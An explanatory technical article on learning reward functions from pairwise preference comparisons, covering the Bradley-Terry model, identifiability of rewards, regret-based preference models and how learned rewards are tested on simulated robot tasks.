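# How reward-model design and the choice of trajectories affect rewards learned from preferences

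## How a reward is learned from comparisons of behaviour

Preference-based reward learning fits a reward function to judgements of which of two behaviours is better. It can be used to train an agent (a program that acts in an environment) when nobody can write a formula for what the agent should do. A person, or a program standing in for a person, picks the better of two short pieces of behaviour. Hundreds or thousands of these choices provide enough data to train a reward model, usually a neural network, which assigns a number to each moment of behaviour. The agent then learns to make the total of these numbers as high as it can.

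Learning from comparisons is useful because people can often recognise good behaviour without being able to specify it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is unclear how to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, but anyone can compare two attempts. The paper extended the method to deep neural networks, and most later work builds on its procedure.

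### States, actions and return

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step the agent is in some state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. OpenAI's introductory page *Part 1* distinguishes a state, which is a complete description of the environment, from an observation, which may leave things out. In many simulated tasks the two are nearly the same.

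HalfCheetah, a simulated robot used in many of these experiments, illustrates these terms. It is a two-dimensional runner with nine links and eight joints. The Farama Foundation's documentation, *Half Cheetah*, defines an action as a list of six numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torques on the joints, and an observation as a list of 17 numbers. The robot earns reward for moving forward and loses it for moving backward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used a version whose reward is a weighted sum of forward speed and a penalty for large torques.

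A policy is the agent's rule for mapping each state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. Running a policy for a full episode produces a trajectory, the sequence of states the agent visits and actions it takes. A HalfCheetah trajectory lasts 1,000 steps by default. Comparisons are usually between segments, which are short pieces of a trajectory, say 50 consecutive steps.

The return of a trajectory is the total reward along it. Many algorithms discount later rewards, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out:

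R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Preference-based learning has the same goal, but the reward model supplies the rewards in the sum.

### From comparisons to a reward

A labeller compares whole segments, while the agent needs a reward at every step. The bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write R(A) for the sum of the rewards that the reward model gives to the steps of segment A, and R(B) for the same sum over segment B. The model assumes that the labeller prefers A with probability

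P(A ≻ B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))]

The probability depends only on the difference between the sums. It is one half when the sums are equal and approaches 1 as A's sum increases relative to the other. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other.

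Suppose that the reward model currently scores two three-step segments like this:

| Segment | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.731. For B it is 0.269.

Training compares this prediction with the label by means of the cross-entropy loss:

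loss = −[μ(A) ln P(A ≻ B) + μ(B) ln P(B ≻ A)]

The label μ puts weight 1 on the segment the labeller chose and 0 on the other, or a half on each for a tie. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. If the labeller chose B, it is −ln 0.269 = 1.313, and for a tie it is the average of the two, 0.813. The total loss is the sum over all comparisons in the dataset.

The derivative of the loss with respect to R(A) is the predicted probability of A minus the label's weight on A. If the labeller chooses A, the derivative is −0.269 and training pushes R(A) up. The less expected choice, B, gives a derivative of 0.731, which pushes R(A) down more strongly. R(B) gets the opposite push in both cases. Since R(A) is a plain sum, the rewards of all three steps in A get the same push, whichever step the labeller had in mind. A single comparison therefore doesn't show which step made the difference.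 The network can learn that only from many comparisons in which similar steps appear alongside different ones.

Summing rewards over a segment is also a contested assumption about human psychology. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives the example of a task with a reward of −1 per step. Two segments both total −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each equally often. The paper instead scores a segment by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. Regret favours one of the two segments, which the paper suggests most readers would also prefer. The paper reports that regret describes real human preferences better than summed reward does. Summed reward is still the usual choice, and *PrefO2O* (October 2026), for example, uses the formula and loss given above.

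### The training loop

Fitting a reward model once, to a fixed pile of comparisons, is possible. Christiano and colleagues instead alternated between reward learning and agent training. McKinney and colleagues divide the cycle into four phases:

1. Collect trajectories. The current policy acts in the environment and the program stores the resulting states and actions, without rewards. At the start the policy is random, so the first trajectories show little more than flailing. In the 2017 robotics experiments a quarter of all comparisons came from this untrained policy.

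2. Elicit preferences. The program cuts segments out of the stored trajectories and shows them in pairs, in 2017 as video clips of one to two seconds. The labeller picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair. The instructions to the 2017 contractors were to judge only events visible in the clip, and an average answer took them three to five seconds. Labelling everything is out of the question, since 1,000 segments already make 499,500 possible pairs.

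3. Fit the reward. Gradient descent adjusts the reward model to lower the cross-entropy loss on the comparisons gathered so far.

4. Improve the policy. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, with the reward model's output in place of a real reward. The improved policy then supplies the next batch of trajectories.

In the 2017 system, these processes ran in parallel. McKinney and colleagues ran them one after another. In their HalfCheetah experiments, they repeated the cycle 50 times, collecting 40 new comparisons of 50-step segments each time, for a total of 2,000.

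The method needs little feedback. With 700 comparisons, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the results ranged from better than ordinary reinforcement learning on some games to clearly worse on others.

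The loop has changed little since then, though the labeller is sometimes a model instead of a person. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model, a network that takes in both images and text, judges the behaviour of a simulated robot arm. Training still alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy.

One feature of the loop matters for everything that follows. The policy determines which behaviour the labeller sees, the labels shape the reward model, and the reward model trains the policy. The dataset is thus a record of what one particular agent happened to do while it was learning. (Christiano and colleagues also tried gathering all the comparisons at the start, with much worse results.)

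### Why researchers use synthetic labels

In most of the controlled experiments, a program answers the comparisons instead of a person. It bases its answers on the task's known reward function, called the true reward. The learner sees the answers but not the true reward. After training, the experimenter uses the true reward to score the agent. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used this method on three simulated robot tasks, including feeding a patient with a spoon.

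Researchers use synthetic labels to speed up experiments and to make failures easier to diagnose. Testing a design choice properly can take dozens of training runs, each with thousands of labels, and Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, considered human input prohibitive for that kind of benchmarking. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, listed two possible causes of failure with synthetic labels: the reward model fails to fit the data, or the agent fails to maximise the learned reward. They listed two more with human labels: the labeller makes mistakes, or has an idea of good play that differs from the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, the human labeller penalised the character's death, which did not reduce the score.

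Synthetic labellers come in several kinds. Christiano and colleagues used an oracle that always picks the segment with the higher total true reward. McKinney and colleagues drew labels at random with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so if the sums in the example above were true rewards, the labeller would choose A about 73% of the time. The size of the gap between two totals can be estimated from how often such a labeller picks each segment, but an oracle's answers show only which total is larger. Lee and colleagues multiplied the sums by a constant β that sets how rational the labeller is. At β = 0 it picks either segment with equal probability, and as β grows its answers approach the oracle's. Lee and colleagues also built labellers that flip 10% of their answers or give more weight to the end of a segment.

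How far such results carry over to people depends on the task. In the 2017 robotics experiments, human feedback ranged from half as efficient as synthetic feedback to equally efficient. It did better on one task, a four-legged walker, apparently because the labellers were told to favour an upright posture. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that several existing methods scored higher with scripted labellers than with human ones on some easy tasks, and warns that scripted evaluation can mislead. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single method averaged 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones, but on one walking dataset its score fell from 108.1 to 90.8.

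*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports the most extreme mismatch between human labels and the true, programmed reward. On two datasets of a robot hand handling a pen, the labels contradicted that reward in 60% and 55% of cases. The paper treats this as noise, but random answers would be wrong about half the time, so the 60% figure suggests that the labellers were partly judging something else.

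Synthetic experiments are therefore most informative when the reward model fails. Every label comes from the assumed formula, so human error cannot be the cause. Success with synthetic labels is weaker evidence about what would happen with human labels.

### Samplers, relearners and the reuse of a reward

The loop produces a trained agent and a reward model. McKinney and colleagues call the agent the sampler, because its behaviour supplied the trajectories for comparison. A relearner is a new, randomly initialised agent that trains on the reward model after it has been frozen, when further labels can no longer correct it. A relearning failure occurs when the relearner behaves badly under the true reward even though the sampler behaved well. Training a relearner therefore tests the reward model, and researchers still use this test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward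 Hacking* (2025) applied it to hand-written rewards corrected using human preferences.

Someone who only needs a policy for the exact training environment can keep the sampler and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but argue that such a method learns a policy, with the reward model as a helpful intermediate step, and should not count as learning a reward.

A reward model is more useful if it can be reused. If a better reinforcement learning algorithm or a different agent architecture comes along, retraining on an existing reward model would save the cost of new labels. A reusable reward would also help if the environment changed. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on learned rewards after altering the environment's dynamics, the rules by which actions change the state. Researchers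 were still pursuing transferable rewards in November 2026, when Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose the dynamics under which to collect expert data. Both methods learn from demonstrations, so these papers show that people want transferable rewards, but not that preference comparisons produce them.

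In robotics, some reward models are now built mainly to be reused. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained one on over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot. It learns from both estimates of progress on a task and comparisons between trajectories. They constructed many of the comparisons automatically, for example by pairing a successful attempt with a failed one or playing part of a video backwards. They then used the model to train policies, filter data and detect failures, with success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative in each category. They deliberately included failed attempts in the training data because a reward model often has to score behaviour far from what it was trained on, such as the mistakes of an agent that is still exploring.

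### Recovery and generalisation

Reuse raises two questions. The first is whether even unlimited comparisons would determine the intended reward. They would not determine it fully. In the worked example, adding 5 to the reward of every step raises both sums by 15 and changes no prediction. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry scores are never unique for this reason. Whether this ambiguity is harmful depends on what the reward is for.

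The second question is whether the learned reward is accurate off-distribution, for behaviour that is rare in the dataset or absent from it. Pukdee and colleagues proved that if some set of scores can reproduce the labellers' true preference probabilities, then minimising the loss with unlimited data recovers those probabilities. This guarantee covers only pairs that the data source compares. Suppose that every HalfCheetah segment in a dataset shows the robot running upright. The reward model's score for a robot on its back then depends on how the network extrapolates. Because a HalfCheetah episode never ends early, a relearner that flips over can keep collecting that score for the rest of the 1,000 steps. Kaufmann and colleagues point to the underlying mismatch between training the reward model to predict comparisons and later using it to train an agent.

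The learned reward depends on both the design of the reward model and the data used to train it. The design choices are which inputs the reward model receives, how large the network is, whether to combine several models in an ensemble, and how to scale the output. The data vary in which agent produced the trajectories and how long it had trained, how much of the possible behaviour the trajectories cover, which pairs the labeller sees and when, and how many of the labeller's answers are wrong.

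## Which rewards unlimited comparisons can identify

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable under several kinds of comparison. They assumed finitely many states and actions, labels that follow the assumed formula exactly, and enough data to determine every preference probability.

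### Groups of rewards that the data cannot separate

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that maps a reward function R to f(R), the data R would generate in the limit of infinite data. The invariance partition of f puts two reward functions R₁ and R₂ in the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂). A learner that fits the data perfectly may learn any reward function in the true reward's group, and more data of the same kind won't help it identify the true one.

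The intended use of the reward is also a function, g, which might return the set of optimal policies, for instance. The ambiguity is harmless if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), so that rewards that produce the same comparisons also give the same result in use. For example, if a labeller always picks the segment with the higher total reward, doubling every reward changes neither the answers nor the optimal policies. The unknown scale therefore doesn't matter to someone who wants only a policy, but it does matter to someone who wants to know how many dollars a detour costs.

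### Potential shaping

Many data sources cannot detect a change called potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, with Φ = 0 at states that end an episode. Then replace the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent collects the potential of the state it enters, discounted by γ, and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Over a three-step segment, the added terms are

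[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last potentials remain. Over n steps, the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). On an endless trajectory, γⁿ shrinks to zero and the sum becomes −Φ(s₀). The return of every policy that starts from s₀ therefore falls by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best even though the individual rewards may look completely different.

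### What each kind of comparison determines

The theorems are about transitions. A transition is a state, an action and the next state. It is impossible if the environment never produces it, and unreachable if no episode can reach it from a starting state. "Noisy" answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which the paper calls Boltzmann noise. "Perfect" answers always favour the higher return.

| Comparison | What unlimited data leaves open |
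| --- | --- |
| Segments of any length, noisy answers | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Full trajectories, noisy answers | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Segments of any length, perfect answers | Scale and rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments, much more |
| Full trajectories, perfect answers | At least scale, potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards of unreachable transitions |

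The result for noisy segments is surprisingly strong, and its proof takes one line. Compare a single transition with an empty segment, which contains no steps and so has a return of zero. If the labeller chooses the transition with probability p, its reward is

R = (1/β) ln[p / (1 − p)]

With β = 1, a labeller who picks the transition 88% of the time reveals a reward of about 2. Repeating this for every possible transition recovers the whole reward function up to scale. The learner must know β to determine the scale.

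Comparisons of full trajectories give less information about the reward than comparisons of segments. If all starting states have the same potential k, shaping lowers every full trajectory's return by k, so the differences between returns don't change. Segments can reveal the shaping because they end in different states, so their returns include different terms γⁿΦ(sₙ). Full trajectories are just as useful for finding an optimal policy in the same environment, since neither shaping nor the rewards of unreachable transitions affect that policy.

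### Why perfect answers reveal less

A labeller who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does, because the frequency of the mistakes reflects the size of the gap between the returns. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) specifies which rewards are compatible with each kind of answer. There, a known choice probability fixes the difference between two returns, while a perfect answer gives only an inequality between them.

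Skalse and colleagues prove that even perfect segment comparisons never determine the scale of the reward. In the worst case, they cannot rule out any change that keeps the transitions in the same order and keeps zero rewards at zero. How close a task comes to this worst case depends on the environment. If one action earns 1 and another earns 1 + γ, where γ is the discount factor, the labeller rates one step of the second equal to two steps of the first, which fixes the ratio of their rewards. If only one transition has a non-zero reward, any value with the right sign for that reward is consistent with the comparisons.

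This ambiguity can change the best policy. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons of equal-length segments always lead to a reward with the same optimal policies as the true reward. They prove that the summed-reward model is not identifiable when answers are perfect, when episodes can vary in length, or when segments last a single step.

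For perfect answers, they give the example of a choice between a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one that earns either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action earns 0.5 on average, so it is better. If the prize is 9 instead of 11, the average falls to −0.5 and the safe action is better. In both cases, a perfect labeller ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so the comparisons cannot show whether the gamble is worth taking.

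Noisy answers can distinguish the two prizes, but the difference in choice rates is tiny. With β = 1, the labeller would choose the safe outcome over a prize of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and over a prize of 9 about once in 8,100. No experiment in this field collects enough labels to measure that difference. Skalse and colleagues warn that the extra information depends on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds of error would not provide it. The labeller could also reveal the relative sizes of the rewards by comparing gambles instead of their outcomes.

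The same problem can arise when nothing is random. Suppose that an agent can leave a building by a jump with reward −10 or by two stairs with equal rewards. A perfect labeller who sees only single steps prefers a stair to the jump whether each stair has reward −1 or −8. The two stairs total −2 in the first case and −16 in the second, so the best exit changes. Knox and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind for every fixed segment length. Comparing the whole staircase with the jump would show which exit is better, but it requires comparing segments of different lengths.

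### When an episode can end early

The failure for episodes of varying length also occurs with noisy answers. For example, suppose an agent in a room can stay or leave through a door at each step, and leaving ends the episode. Every step earns −1, including the step through the door. Leaving immediately gives a return of −1, and staying for 100 steps before leaving gives −101, so the best policy is to leave at once.

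If every step earns +1 instead, leaving immediately gives a total of 1 and staying for 100 steps first gives 101, so the best policy is never to leave.

Three-step segments cannot distinguish these rewards:

| Reward per step | Sum for segment A | Sum for segment B | Difference | P(A ≻ B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| +1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |

A more varied reward would not help. If one step in B crossed mud and this reduced its reward by 1, A's total would be higher by 1 under either reward, and the labeller would choose A 73% of the time. A constant added to every step still cancels when the two segments have the same length, whatever that length is. The learner can therefore identify the mud as bad without being able to tell whether the agent should leave the room.

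The strong theorem of Skalse and colleagues does not contradict this, because it allows comparisons between segments of different lengths. For example, a labeller comparing one ordinary step with an empty segment chooses the step with probability 0.27 if its reward is −1 and 0.73 if its reward is +1, so this comparison is enough to identify the reward's sign. Comparing two steps with three would also work. An experimenter can't sensibly ask a person whether a video clip is better than no clip, so the theorem describes what we could learn in principle under the summed-reward formula more than what we can learn from a normal dataset.

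A more practical remedy is to let segments run past the end of an episode. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* treats a finished episode as if it continued in a final state where every step earns zero. In the room, a three-step segment that leaves immediately then totals −1, against −3 for staying throughout, and the labeller prefers leaving 88% of the time. If each ordinary step earned +1, the totals would be 1 and 3, and the labeller would prefer leaving 12% of the time. The remedy is imperfect when people do not judge segments by summed reward. In the paper's tests with another kind of synthetic label, it brought the learned offset closer to the right value but often left a bias towards or against ending the episode.

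The choice of pairs had a large effect in Knox and colleagues' human experiment. They collected a second batch of pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, the model's learned rewards produced policies worse than acting at random.

If every episode has the same length, the constant is harmless because it adds the same amount to every return. This is the case in HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps. Knox and colleagues suggest that the weakness of the summed-reward model may partly explain why researchers so often impose fixed-length episodes. Fixing the length can remove a failure from a benchmark, but the failure would reappear in a task where the robot can end the episode by finishing, crashing or switching itself off.

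### Segments of a single step

Comparisons of one-step segments cannot identify the discount factor γ, because the discounted sum of a one-step segment is just its immediate reward. But the best policy can depend on γ. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 ten steps later. If γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.70 now, so the agent should take the immediate reward. If γ = 0.99, it is worth 1.81, so the agent should wait.

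Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the learner knows the discount factor γ. A designer with an independent reason for choosing γ can do the same. The problem matters more for language models, where labellers usually compare single responses and the data don't show how much immediate quality is worth giving up for a better conversation later.

### Using the reward after the environment changes

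So far, the agent has used the learned reward in the environment that produced the comparisons. Reusing it under different dynamics is harder if the reward may depend on the next state. Some data sources reveal only the average reward of taking an action in a state, so they don't reveal changes to the reward that preserve this average. Skalse and colleagues call such changes S′-redistribution.

Consider a robot that crosses a frozen pond. In training it reaches the far bank 90% of the time and falls into the water 10% of the time:

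| Outcome of crossing | True reward | Rival reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Far bank | 1 | −25 |
| Water | −9 | 225 |
| Average in training (90% bank) | 0 | 0 |
| Average after a thaw (50% bank) | −4 | 100 |

The rival reward fits averages from training perfectly, but after the thaw it makes the crossing look wonderful. There is nothing special about 100. To make the new average equal any number L, solve two equations, one for the old average and one for the new:

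0.9x + 0.1y = 0 and 0.5x + 0.5y = L

These equations always have a solution because the two sets of outcome probabilities differ. This is why the transfer theorem holds, which states that for every state and action whose dynamics have changed, a reward that fits the training data can have any average in the new environment.

The theorem covers data sources that S′-redistribution does not affect, such as demonstrations by optimal or noisily optimal agents. It does not cover noisy segment comparisons under the summed-reward model. These comparisons can include both a successful crossing and a fall, and so reveal the reward of each, but they do not determine the rewards of impossible transitions. If the ice had never broken in training, no comparison would have included a fall, and the reward for falling would depend on how the network extrapolated. With finite data, the same applies to falls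 that were possible but that no labeller saw.

Restricting the reward model's inputs removes S′-redistribution. If the model receives only the state and action, it must give the crossing a single reward, which has to equal the training average of 0. This rules out the rival reward, but it also rules out the true one, whose average drops to −4 after the thaw while the model's stays at 0. A model that receives only the state can do better here by penalizing being in the water, which remains correct when the ice melts. Restricting the inputs therefore helps when the true reward depends only on the inputs that remain. Otherwise, it removes the ambiguity but makes the learned reward wrong.

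Potential shaping is rarer under these restrictions but still possible. The added term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) normally depends on the next state, so a restricted model usually cannot represent it. In a deterministic environment, however, the state and action determine the next state, so a state-action model can represent every potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that demonstrations determine a state-only reward up to a constant if the dynamics rule out every non-constant shaping that depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier analyses of demonstrations missed part of the ambiguity because they left the next state out of the reward.

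### Regret as a repair

Knox and colleagues proposed to replace summed reward with regret. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return available from state s, and Q*(s, a) the expected return from taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. Then

regret(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

The optimal advantage is the same quantity with the opposite sign. With regret summed over each segment, the preference formula becomes

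P(A ≻ B) = 1 / [1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B))]

In the room where every step earns −1, leaving immediately has a regret of 0. Staying for one step before leaving gives −2 instead of −1, so staying has a regret of 1. A labeller who follows the formula chooses the leaving step 73% of the time, although both segments contain one step with the same reward. If each step earns +1 instead and γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 10 and leaving is worth 1. Leaving then has a regret of 9, so the labeller usually chooses the staying step. Preferences based on regret can therefore distinguish these two rewards, which preferences based on summed reward cannot do.

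Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons identify the right set of optimal policies, even when the answers contain no errors and the discount factor is unknown. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so the optimal segments rank highest. Their actions show which choices are optimal in each state, and that determines the optimal policies. The proof assumes only that the labeller prefers the segment with lower regret more than half the time and is indifferent between segments with equal regret, so it doesn't depend on the logistic formula.

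This guarantee covers policies in the training environment and does not extend to reusing the reward elsewhere. Skalse and colleagues prove that neither potential shaping nor S′-redistribution changes the optimal advantage. A labeller who judges by regret rates the decision to cross the pond the same whether the ice holds or breaks, so the transfer theorem applies. Regret-based labels can therefore be less informative than summed-reward labels for someone who wants a reward that still works under new dynamics.

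The regret model also makes stronger assumptions about people. It assumes that they recognise optimal behaviour when they see it and that they prefer a good decision with an unlucky outcome to a bad decision with a lucky one. To test the fit, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The regret model predicted held-out answers with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always learned rewards that led to near-optimal policies. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model succeeded more often. This is decent evidence that people consider more than the rewards inside a clip, but it comes from one small, deterministic game whose rewards the subjects knew.

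If people judge by regret, the usual summed-reward procedure learns an estimate of the optimal advantage and treats it as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* proves that using the exact advantage as the reward would preserve all the optimal policies, because its highest value in every state is zero. An estimate's highest value may not be zero, and if some loop of states then has a positive total reward, the agent can circle there forever instead of finishing the task. This may help explain why summed-reward learning works as often as it does, and why it can fail badly when episodes have no fixed length.

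A deeper objection is that when people hold false beliefs, a regret-based learner can infer goals they don't have. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot to reach some treasure and wrongly thinks that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. The person therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. A regret-based learner that uses the real layout, and assumes the person knows it too, infers a large reward on the left.

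Marklund and Van Roy instead score a segment by its summed reward plus V(s), the person's estimate of the future return from the segment's last state. The learner fits the reward and V together, so V can account for the false belief. They tested this on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated people who shared a goal but disagreed about whether the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the same reward from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons of short trajectories to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 states. Learning was faster when both trajectories ended in the same state, because V then cancelled out. The method also recovers a suitable reward from people who do judge by summed reward, since V can be zero everywhere.

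Later proposals change other assumptions. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) distinguishes regret from optimal advantage by including the policy that produced the segment, so the same action can receive a different score if a weaker agent took it. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between summed reward and regret, in which the labeller needs to understand how events tend to unfold under the policy shown, but not what the best policy would do. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to training language models.

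Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change the labellers instead of the preference model. In the delivery game, people trained to judge by summed reward or by regret gave answers closer to the corresponding model than untrained people did. Only the regret training led to better learned rewards, and the rewards learned from the summed-reward group's answers performed comparatively poorly.

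## How to test a learned reward

Identifiability theorems describe what unlimited data would determine. An experimenter with a finite dataset and one trained network still has to find out whether that network's output is a good reward. Researchers use four main tests:

| Test | What it measures | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | How often the reward model predicts the labeller's choice | Held-out pairs resemble the training pairs, while a newly trained agent may behave quite differently |
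| Sampler performance | True return of the agent trained alongside the reward model | The sampler learned from many successive versions of the reward, not just the final one |
| Relearner performance | True return of a new agent trained on the frozen reward model | Weak training can make a good reward look bad, and a forgiving environment can make a bad one look good |
| Distance to the true reward | Disagreement between two reward functions over a chosen set of transitions | The answer depends on which transitions the experimenter chooses |

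Held-out accuracy requires only labels, so you can measure it without knowing the true reward. The sampler and relearner tests require some way to judge an agent's behaviour, and computing the distance requires the true reward function or a good substitute.

### High accuracy and poor behaviour

Tien and colleagues showed that high held-out accuracy does not guarantee a good learned reward. In their Reacher task, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the patient's arm. For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward. To get recordings of varying skill, they then replaced some of the policy's actions with random ones. The chance of a random action ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 20.

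They compared every possible pair among 40, 120 or 324 trajectories, which gives 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons, and the true reward supplied the labels. They then trained a policy on the finished reward model for a million steps. The test set contained 1,770 comparisons among 60 other trajectories. The results are averages over three runs:

| Task | Comparisons | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
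| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | 4.0% | 82.7% |
| | 7,140 | 96.2% | 5.3% | |
| | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10.0% | |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 99.0% |
| | 7,140 | 96.0% | 43.7% | |
| | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | |
| Itch Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| | 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.3% | |
| | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | |

More data raised both accuracy and success within each task, and in Feeding the gain in success was large. But success rates at similar accuracy differed widely between tasks. At about 96% accuracy, the Feeding robot succeeded 44% of the time and the Reacher arm 5%. Even within a task, when labels were noisy, some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% that had learned from less data.

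One reason is that most of the test comparisons were probably easy. If ten of the 60 test trajectories came from each noise level, 1,500 of the 1,770 pairs compared a trajectory from a more random policy with one from a less random policy. A reward model can rank most of these pairs correctly even if it measures skill only roughly.

More seriously, the test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs. In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward folded the arm and spun it very fast. The reward model had correctly scored an ordinary folded arm below a successful reach, but the recordings contained no such fast spinning, so no held-out pair could reveal that the model scored it highly.

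### Ruling out weak optimisation

A bad policy doesn't prove that the reward is bad, because the reinforcement learning algorithm may have failed to maximise it. To separate the two explanations, Tien and colleagues took the policy trained on the learned reward and a good policy trained on the true reward, and scored both under both rewards. With the largest dataset, the average returns were:

| Task | Learned reward: policy trained on it | Learned reward: good policy | True reward: policy trained on learned reward | True reward: good policy |
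| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | 45.0 | 3.4 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 277.2 | 124.0 | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 16.6 | 10.3 | −47.2 | 248.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 190.6 | 816.0 | 1,236.7 | 3,446.6 |

In the first three tasks, the algorithm found behaviour with a higher learned return than the good policy's. The error must be in the learned reward, not the optimisation, because a better optimiser would be even less likely to settle on the good policy.

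HalfCheetah shows the opposite pattern. Under the learned reward, the good policy's return was more than four times that of the policy the algorithm found, so training clearly fell short. Tien and colleagues conclude that this reward was more or less aligned with the true one and that better-tuned training would probably have worked. They may be right, but the check can only show that a reward is wrong. It compares two policies, and a stronger optimiser might find a third that behaves badly and scores above 816.

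### From sampler to relearner

These reward models learned from a fixed dataset, so there was no sampler and every policy was in effect a relearner. In the usual loop, the sampler's own performance is the easiest result to report, but it is weak evidence about the reward. The sampler learns from a series of reward models, and new labels on its recent behaviour keep correcting them. By the end, the reward model only has to be accurate near the behaviour that the sampler has already reached, which is not where a new agent starts.

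Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, measured a large gap of this kind in a maze where an agent has to get round a wall. They used two versions of an adversarial method that learns a reward from demonstrations while training an agent on it. The agents trained alongside the rewards had average returns of −5.4 and −5.1, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward. Judged only by these agents, both rewards would have looked nearly perfect, but new agents trained on the finished rewards got −27.3 and −30.7.

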